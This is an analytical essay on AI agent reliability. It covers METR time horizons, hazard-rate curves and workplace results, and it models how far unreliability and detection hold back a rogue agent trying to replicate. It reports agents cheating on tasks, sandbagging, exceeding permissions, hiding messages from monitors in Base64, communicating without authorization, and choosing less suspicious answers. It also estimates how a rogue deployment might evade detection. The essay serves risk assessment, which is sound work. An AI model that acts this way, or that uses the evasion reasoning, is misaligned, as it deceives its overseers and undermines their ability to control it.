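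This is good news about toxic replies and bad advice, the kind of lower-impact errors Tsoy's model covers. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Competition helps because an accident costs the firm money, through its reputation or a penalty. If accidents cost firms nothing (*b* = 0), their target would also be zero, and competition would have no effect. Harm from a rogue agent could cost the firm almost nothing when it falls on strangers and nobody can trace it, though using the formula this way goes beyond what Tsoy intended. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. It therefore can't represent the memory repair, which customers want because it makes the agent more useful, but which leaves outsiders worse off.

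Instead of relying on fines and subsidies, governments can require a limit that customers won't pay for, as the EU has done with logging for high-risk AI systems. Somebody then has to check that the limit works, and Anderson's experience with computer security shows how this can go wrong. Under an American scheme known as the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the company selling the product chose and paid the evaluator, so it had a strong incentive to pick the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the system unsatisfactory in all of them.

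AI companies' safety frameworks had no standardized external audits when Bengio and colleagues reviewed them in early 2026. Auditors of AI agents would also face a problem that earlier evaluators did not, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An agent might therefore stay within its limits during an audit and ignore them afterward.

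## How reliable agents have become on long tasks

If the argument about markets is right, agents should be getting more reliable quickly, because customers complain about unreliability more than anything else. In 2023, the best agents in tests could finish tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by late 2026 the best could finish tasks that take a person about a week. But these agents still fail many ordinary requests, and it is less clear how close they are to getting a task right every time.

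Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To finish it 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and research engineering, estimated how long skilled people need for each, and tested 12 models from 2019 to 2025 on them.

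To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and less if β is smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

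METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work alone. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from professionals who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project might be much quicker.

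### From minutes to a working week

Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart that May, reached about 16 hours. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Mythos Preview's horizon falls to 4 hours when the required success rate is 80%.

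METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, it published new results from much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

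The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to a customer who wants to rely on an agent. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold, while the 50% horizon grew a little more than threefold. This looks like the improvement in reliability we would expect from the argument about markets, though some of it is an artifact. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting between the two measurements, and the correction raised 80% horizons generally. A March 2026 METR analysis found that other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon or cut its 50% horizon by as much as 35%.

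Measurements of the best models are also uncertain because few tasks were hard enough for them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate for the model fell from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop came from a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

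Cheating can change the result even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got a passing score by cheating. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. For a customer, counting the attempts as failures makes the most sense, since software that only appears to work may be worse than none.

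### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

A model's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that this rate might be constant for each model. Success would then decay like a radioactive element:

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. (Time here still means the time a person would need, since the data do not record when in a task an agent went wrong.)

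Hamilton (2026) tested this idea by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's results:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as Ord had proposed. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. The obvious interpretation is that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas an agent is more likely to fail at any point. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall but not lower values of *k*.

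Ord accepted this result in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he notes that a lower *k* is better for very long tasks but worse for short ones. The table shows this for three workers who all succeed on half of ten-hour tasks.

| Worker | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 93% | 6% | 9 minutes |
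| Agent (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 20% | 31 seconds |
| Person (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |

The last figure is absurd, because a professional who succeeds at ten-hour jobs half the time can surely be trusted with tasks longer than half a second. A curve that fits results for tasks of moderate difficulty can still be badly wrong about tasks that a worker almost never fails.

This is one reason why nobody knows the 99% horizons of today's agents. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. Yet Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart when failures are as rare as one in 10,000, and METR has about 230. The tasks would also have to be very short, and a few broken ones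 could ruin the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow in much the same way as horizons at other success rates, but a customer can't work out from this how long they are now.

Even the claim that agents' hazard rates fall during a task is now in doubt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve cannot establish this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Half of attempts therefore fail in the first hour, but only 18% of the rest fail in the second. The failure rate falls even though the risk within each task is constant, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and the attempts that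 last are mostly easy ones.

Zhao proposes looking at repeated attempts at the same task instead. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. Succeeding twice is harder if the hazard falls during a task, because the agent has to get through the risky early stage both times, and easier if the hazard rises.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's original dataset, the results pointed to a rising one. In the newer dataset, the results depended on how METR had obtained its human times. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which these data can't confirm. A simpler explanation for the results may be that human time is a poor guide to what an agent finds difficult.

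METR's account of GPT-5 fits that explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Customers can learn not to give an agent tasks it always fails. The inconsistent third may cause them more trouble, because an agent that succeeds at one of these tasks once may fail at it the next time.

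### Getting the same task right every time

A success rate alone can't distinguish an agent that is unpredictable from one that has clear limits. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore propose twelve measures of reliability under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
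- Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

One of the consistency measures is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds in eight out of ten attempts at every task scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others has the same overall success rate but scores 1.

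Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers had similar results. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

This is evidence against the idea that markets are quickly making agents dependable, but the consistency measure makes progress look smaller than it is. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it. If a better model succeeds half the time, the score falls to zero, although most customers would prefer that model.

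The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Both models were tested on ShellBench, a newer test in which agents do personal errands using emails, calendars, receipts and chats. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, the researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed 79.5% of the time to notice that a child needed to be collected from school. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

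So a model that can do a week of engineering work half the time may still be a poor choice for everyday errands. ShellBench did not test the software that companies sell with their own consumer agents, and that software might catch some of these mistakes. But its errands are closer to what many customers want done than METR's engineering tasks are.

### Results from the workplace

OpenAI has begun to publish results from its own researchers' use of agents. The first version of its *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A November update with the same title estimates how often the agents succeed on their own, and the first two rows of this table show those rates. The other rows are rough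 estimates from putting those rates into METR's formula.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much more likely to succeed at a long task, but researchers could not safely hand over much longer tasks without checking the work. The 80% estimates are fragile because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

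Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the fuller data. After adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. A comparable chart published with Google DeepMind's Gemini Argon model gives about 9 minutes. Estimates that extend METR's chart to newer models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues the gap is growing.

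Much of the gap probably comes from how METR measures human time. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field might finish a task in as little as a tenth of the time METR's testers need. A two-hour job for an OpenAI researcher could therefore count as 20 hours on METR's scale. That would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of about three and four.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people, their goals may change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. In 2025, METR gave agents real software tasks and compared automatic scores with people's judgments of the same work. METR suggested that automatic scoring might help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, even though AI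 tools had slowed down experienced developers in a trial where many tasks were about that long.

The 80% horizon also depends on the mix of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. When such different jobs are averaged together, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, which makes the 80% horizon short. A researcher who only asked agents to monitor training runs would find them much more dependable than the average.

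Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate will understate progress if they trust agents with harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

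METR's November tests included some work that a program can't easily check. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. Customers may therefore be willing to pay for better judgment long before developers know how to supply it.

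### What buyers will pay for

Demand for agents is already strong despite their failures. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at the company's list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The researchers work for a company that makes agents, the trade was hypothetical, and their answers don't separate reliability from speed or skill. But the answers show that an agent can be very valuable to people even if it fails at more than half of their three-hour tasks.

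Using an agent that often fails makes sense when its mistakes are quick to find. If an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, it saves an average of 1.4 hours per attempt before anyone checks the work. A programmer who can test the result in ten minutes still saves more than an hour, but a lawyer who needs two hours to check a contract loses time, and would save time only if the agent succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

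Customers like the lawyer have the strongest reason to pay for reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that they can learn almost nothing from a 50% success rate about whether they can depend on an agent. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that companies won't hand over control because of a record on METR's chart alone. A developer that made agents reliable enough for such work could sell to customers who now hold back.

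Customers like the programmer put less pressure on developers to make agents reliable, because they can manage with an unreliable one by testing its work and sending back what fails. A rogue agent would have to find its own mistakes, and some might expose it before it could correct them.

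## Whether unreliability still stops a rogue agent

An agent that makes mistakes may fail if it goes rogue. The argument is that a rogue project is long, so errors accumulate, and a single error can end it if people notice. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the presenter Rob Wiblin says that to spread between computers and keep running for weeks, the agent would have to work out what was monitoring it, keep its passwords working, start backup copies and exchange messages with them, all without a catastrophic mistake. If someone investigated, the agent's transcripts, the cloud records and the login details would all have to be consistent.

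METR wrote about such projects in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes what replication might involve now. The model would copy its parameters to an outside server, set up software to run itself there, and then earn or steal enough money to keep paying for computers. Anthropic expected the first stage to require several highly suspicious actions. Keeping the operation going undetected would take sustained work that was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits.

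### A month of work without a fatal error

Suppose a rogue project would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about what METR measured for Mythos Preview. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent's chance of success halves every 16 hours, so after ten halvings it is about 0.1%.

The agent is more likely to succeed under the other curves. The Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range for the best models, gives about 6%. METR's curve gives 9% if we set its slope from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours. The table repeats the calculation for longer horizons.

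| 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row roughly matches GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about a working week. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 160 hours a little over seven months later.

Small differences in an agent's time horizon greatly change its chance of completing a long project, and METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy METR's measurements are, according to Lee. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, an agent with a 5-hour horizon, the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, has a one in four billion chance of completing the 160-hour project. With a 66-hour horizon, the top of the range, the chance is 19%.

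In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam trusts workplace results more than benchmarks, and those results suggest a much lower chance. OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, which gives a chance of about 1 in 8,000 even on the Weibull curve. If METR's testers would need ten times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the horizon becomes 22 hours and the chance rises to about 10%.

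A rogue project also differs from the tasks in METR's tests. According to METR's own list of the differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, very few of the tasks punish mistakes and none involve other agents. A rogue agent would have people working against it and could not undo some of its mistakes, so its horizon is probably shorter for this kind of work than for programming. On the other hand, a rogue agent might do well enough with part of its plan, whereas a benchmark has a fixed standard for success. If the agent started forty copies of itself and people found thirty, ten would still be running.

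### A thousand attempts

Even a 0.1% chance of success is worrying if the agent can try often enough. Assuming a constant hazard and a 16-hour horizon, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 62% chance of at least one success. At about 6% per attempt, eleven attempts would give slightly better than even odds.

But attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies have the same weaknesses. In one range of task lengths, GPT-5 failed about a third of METR's tasks every time. Suppose a model has no chance of completing 99 out of 100 rogue projects and a 10% chance of completing the other one. Its average success rate is 0.1%, as before. But if a thousand copies attempt the same project, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1%, because the project is probably one that the model can't do.

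Failed attempts also warn the defenders. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading the company to block all later attempts, the agents get about ten attempts on average. Their chance of ever succeeding is then about 1%, however many copies are waiting to try. Anthropic argues similarly about theft of its models, saying it expects its monitoring to catch a failed attempt and give it time to add protections before the next.

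The copies could try to avoid this by all starting at once, but they would first have to agree on a plan. Anthropic thought an employee or researcher would probably come across a complex plan that reached hundreds of instances over a few days, since the instances would have to pass it on as text through channels that people and monitors can read. That is less reassuring after the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that OpenAI's agents found an unauthorized way to communicate during the attack and that hundreds eventually joined in. Agents that communicate can also share what they learn from each failure, so later attempts may go better.

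An agent might do better to wait for a good opportunity than to try often. Anthropic tested this with SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one and checks whether it can complete the secret task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the runs in which it wrote out long reasoning, while earlier models almost never did. When told to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed, it attempted just one, with a success rate of about 35%. But on a similar test, the same instruction made it try less often and succeed in a smaller share of its attempts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably recognize a good opportunity.

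An agent can also avoid attention by misbehaving so rarely that testers never see it. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Some could do this when they had an obvious source of random numbers or a method for producing them. Without that help, every model's rate fell to zero. These results could be misleading if the models deliberately did badly, which Anthropic considered unlikely but could not rule out.

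### Detection as a second hazard

An agent can avoid every fatal error and still lose if people discover what it is doing. We can add this to the constant-hazard formula as a second risk:

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

As before, *t* is the length of the project and *h* is the 50% horizon. The new term, *d*, is the detection half-life, the time it takes people to discover half of the rogue projects still running. If *d* is 80 hours, a 160-hour project has a 25% chance of escaping detection, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

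| 50% horizon | Avoids fatal errors | Also avoids detection | Share of failures due to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% | 0.02% | 17% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 1.6% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 50% | 12.5% | 67% |
| 1,600 hours | 93% | 23% | 95% |
| No errors | 100% | 25% | 100% |

As errors become rarer, detection becomes the main limit on a rogue agent. With a 16-hour horizon, most projects fail from errors before anyone discovers them. With a 160-hour horizon, detection ends twice as many projects as errors do. Making the agent another ten times more reliable would then less than double its chance of success, whereas halving the detection half-life to 40 hours would cut that chance from 12.5% to about 3%.

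The 80 hours is an assumption, but a plausible one. Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein thought Anthropic might well miss any particular rogue action. But an agent would need many actions to achieve anything important, and Rein expected the company to catch it within days, or at most weeks.

The calculation also measures both risks in the same hours, although the horizon counts hours of human work and detection may depend on elapsed time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, which fits what METR has seen, the 160-hour project takes it 32 hours. With a horizon of 160 human hours and a detection half-life of 80 elapsed hours, its chance of success rises from 12.5% to 38%.

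Speed helps a rogue agent less if its risk of being caught depends on how many actions it takes rather than how much time it spends, because doing the same things five times faster leaves the same evidence. But METR explains that agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions than people do, for example by writing a program in one go, and fewer actions would leave less for an investigator to find.

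Speed doesn't help an agent that has to stay hidden until a certain date. If people discover half of the deployments still hidden each week, about one in 7,400 will last 90 days. The real odds may be worse for the agent because, as Anthropic points out, a long-running deployment would have to get past future safeguards as well as present ones.

Treating the two risks as separate is a more serious simplification, since many errors matter because they lead to detection. 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that agents attempting sabotage gave excuses that didn't hold together, or checked that the sabotage had worked in ways that drew a monitor's attention. A more careful agent would make fewer of these mistakes, so detection would take longer. If the horizon rose to 160 hours and the detection half-life also rose, from 80 hours to 160, the chance of success would be 25%, compared with 12.5% if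 the half-life stayed at 80.

Developers therefore can't assume that detection will stay as good as it is now as agents improve. The safest detection methods work even when the agent makes no mistakes. For instance, a rogue deployment has to run on computers, and Anthropic notes that many of its employees might notice unexplained use of its scarce AI chips. But it considers this only a weak protection.

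A visible error ends a rogue agent's project only if the person who sees it realizes what it means and acts. Companies regularly see their agents cheat on difficult tasks, so an engineer might mistake the first sign of a rogue deployment for ordinary cheating.

### What METR found at four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined how close real agents were to running such a project. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

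METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could obtain about as much computing power as the employee it worked for, use it to run more agents, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely. But the deployment would not have survived if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

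The agents' skills were very uneven. When they could easily check their progress, as in rebuilding a program or searching for security holes, they completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy. Rein wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to get around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Some agents tried to hide messages from monitoring models by writing them in Base64, a standard encoding that those models could read just as easily.

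Agents were also poor at making money, which a rogue agent would need if it had to rent computers. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four runs of a test that gave it $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to earn as much as possible.

Company monitoring also had gaps, both at Anthropic and, according to a later review, at OpenAI (Reuters, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The agents' poor judgment was therefore an important part of the protection.

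The companies had some influence over what METR could publish. They could remove private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

The conclusions may be out of date, because companies have released much more capable models since March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Wiblin (2026) says METR could use the method every six months. No second report on all four companies appears to have come out by early December.

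METR has instead published work on individual companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August assessment closest to this question, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used far more private data but covered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from this danger was low for the models of mid-July.

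Future assessments of Anthropic may be more thorough. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to its systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. The access should help METR judge whether a rogue deployment could last at Anthropic, though it won't answer that question for the other three companies.

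### Whether paid work teaches rogue skills

Some skills that customers pay for also help a rogue agent. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at working around restrictions.

Strategic judgment may improve next, because a company that wants an agent to run a project will pay for one that makes sensible plans and notices when they are failing. Wiblin says that AI developers are trying hard to build this. It is hard to train because a plan's results may take months to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether the plan was good. But if developers succeed, a rogue agent will be able to make better plans too.

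Markets are less likely to improve stealth, since few customers want an agent that hides things from them. Stealth is also hard to practice. A programming agent can run its code, see the error and try again, but a rogue agent that tests a company's monitoring may be caught on the first attempt. Anthropic thought this lack of feedback was one reason Mythos Preview was unlikely to find ways around its monitors, even though the monitors had known weaknesses.

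Tests of Mythos Preview suggest that better performance at paid work doesn't bring an equal improvement in stealth. Anthropic considered the model a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been over their predecessors. It did better than Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, about the same on the other secret-task test, and worse at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. These tests cover only one model and none closely resembles a real rogue project, but the results are what we would expect if stealth were partly a separate skill.

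Training might still teach concealment by accident. When a model cheats on a training task and the grader doesn't notice, it gets the reward for a correct answer. Wiblin argues that this reinforces deception, and that models will have more opportunities for it as developers train them on tasks that are harder to check. In one test, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to choose from and submitted a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. An agent that learned concealment while trying to satisfy a grader could use it for other purposes.

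The same work can also be both paid and rogue. Wiblin describes a task that required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular AI model through an account that had run out of credit. Opus reasoned that the scoring program would check only the answers, so it used a free model it found online instead. An agent might start a rogue deployment for a similar reason, to get more computing power and finish the job, and it would then be using the skills its customer had paid for to pursue the customer's own goal.

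That is closer to what agents have done than a plot to escape is. METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to. Outside artificial tests, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may have no reason to keep a deployment hidden for months, so its project could be much shorter than 160 hours.

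### Projects that can survive mistakes

Some harmful projects don't depend on a long series of successes. One example in Anthropic's assessment is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model that wanted to hold back safety research might write slow code, suggest unpromising experiments or misdiagnose a bug. Each act is simple, and failing at one doesn't stop the others from working. METR similarly distinguishes a thousand separate one-hour problems from a single thousand-hour task.

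Unreliability can even help with this kind of project. If an agent often writes faulty code by accident, people have less reason to suspect that a particular fault was deliberate. The agent would still have to sabotage safety research often enough to matter, while keeping the quality close enough to that of its other work that nobody investigated. Anthropic thought researchers would probably notice serious sandbagging because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work.

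People's distrust of unreliable agents also helps protect against rogue ones. In April, Anthropic said that it did not rely on Claude to do any critical part of its research without human review or other checks for mistakes. These checks exist to catch innocent errors, but they also catch some deliberate ones. For projects that were some employee's main priority, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to lead the company to a fundamentally wrong conclusion or to make a particular experiment take more than four times as long.

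Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. Greater reliability will also give customers a reason to check less, since much of a reliable agent's value is the time saved on checking. For example, a lawyer might stop rereading contracts because the agent nearly always gets them right. This would save two hours per contract, but the lawyer would miss a clause that the agent got wrong on purpose.

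## Memory, continuous running and access to accounts

The lawyer's agent could slip one bad clause into one contract in a single session. For a larger scheme, it would have to remember what it was doing from one contract to the next, keep working after the lawyer went home, and get hold of money or accounts. Companies now sell agents that can do all of this because customers want an assistant that remembers a client's allergies, keeps working when the laptop is closed, and can buy a train ticket.

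### How a product remembers

A model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's memory has to come from the software around the model or from a change to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, lists three places where information can persist: the context, an outside store, and the model's weights (its parameters). It also distinguishes memory from the size of the context window. A model with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

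The simplest way to give an agent memory between sessions is to reload a summary or a file of notes from the last one. The notes have to fit in the context window, and something has to decide in advance what will matter later.

Retrieval lets an agent keep far more information than fits in its context window. The software searches the stored information for whatever is relevant to the current request and adds only that to the context. A user can then ask what to buy for "my photography setup" without listing the equipment again.

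ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the 2024 version saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. These notes went stale, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that selects what to keep from past conversations. The version released in June 2026 also updates memories over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

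Anthropic introduced a similar process for business agents in May, Glasp reports. It reviews earlier sessions, merges duplicates and writes the lessons into plain-text notes. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, said its agents completed about six times as many tasks in tests once they could carry workarounds from one session to another. (They must have been completing fewer than about 17% before, since six times anything higher would be more than 100%.)

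An agent capable of continual learning would instead adjust its own weights as it worked, much as a person gets better at a job by doing it. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes its personal agents as doing this. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, and by default it excludes content from business accounts. What one user teaches an agent might therefore influence a later model that everybody uses, but the agent doesn't learn it while it works.

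### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent has its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud that also holds the user's data and credentials. Muse remembers details that a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's diet, and uses them to make unprompted suggestions. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it can fill in forms, send emails, negotiate the price of a car and buy things.

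A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can also limit a permission to one task or a period of time.

OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later, for customers on its more expensive plans. Each Dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and carries its memory between ChatGPT and workplace apps such as Slack. When it has no assigned task, it looks through the user's connected apps for something useful to do. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The Dot found the unbilled article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. While looking for work unprompted, a Dot is limited to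 read-only tools, which can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser.

Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Sarah Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* reports that by November it had more than 10 million users and shopping had become one of its main uses. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a user count for Dots. That number could be large, because in December the company opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan, and ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

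An agent can seem continuous to its user while consisting of many short runs that share a memory. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when a new message arrives in a channel the user wants to follow. Continuous running is of little use without memory, since each run would begin by working out what the last one had been doing.

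### Plans that outlast a session

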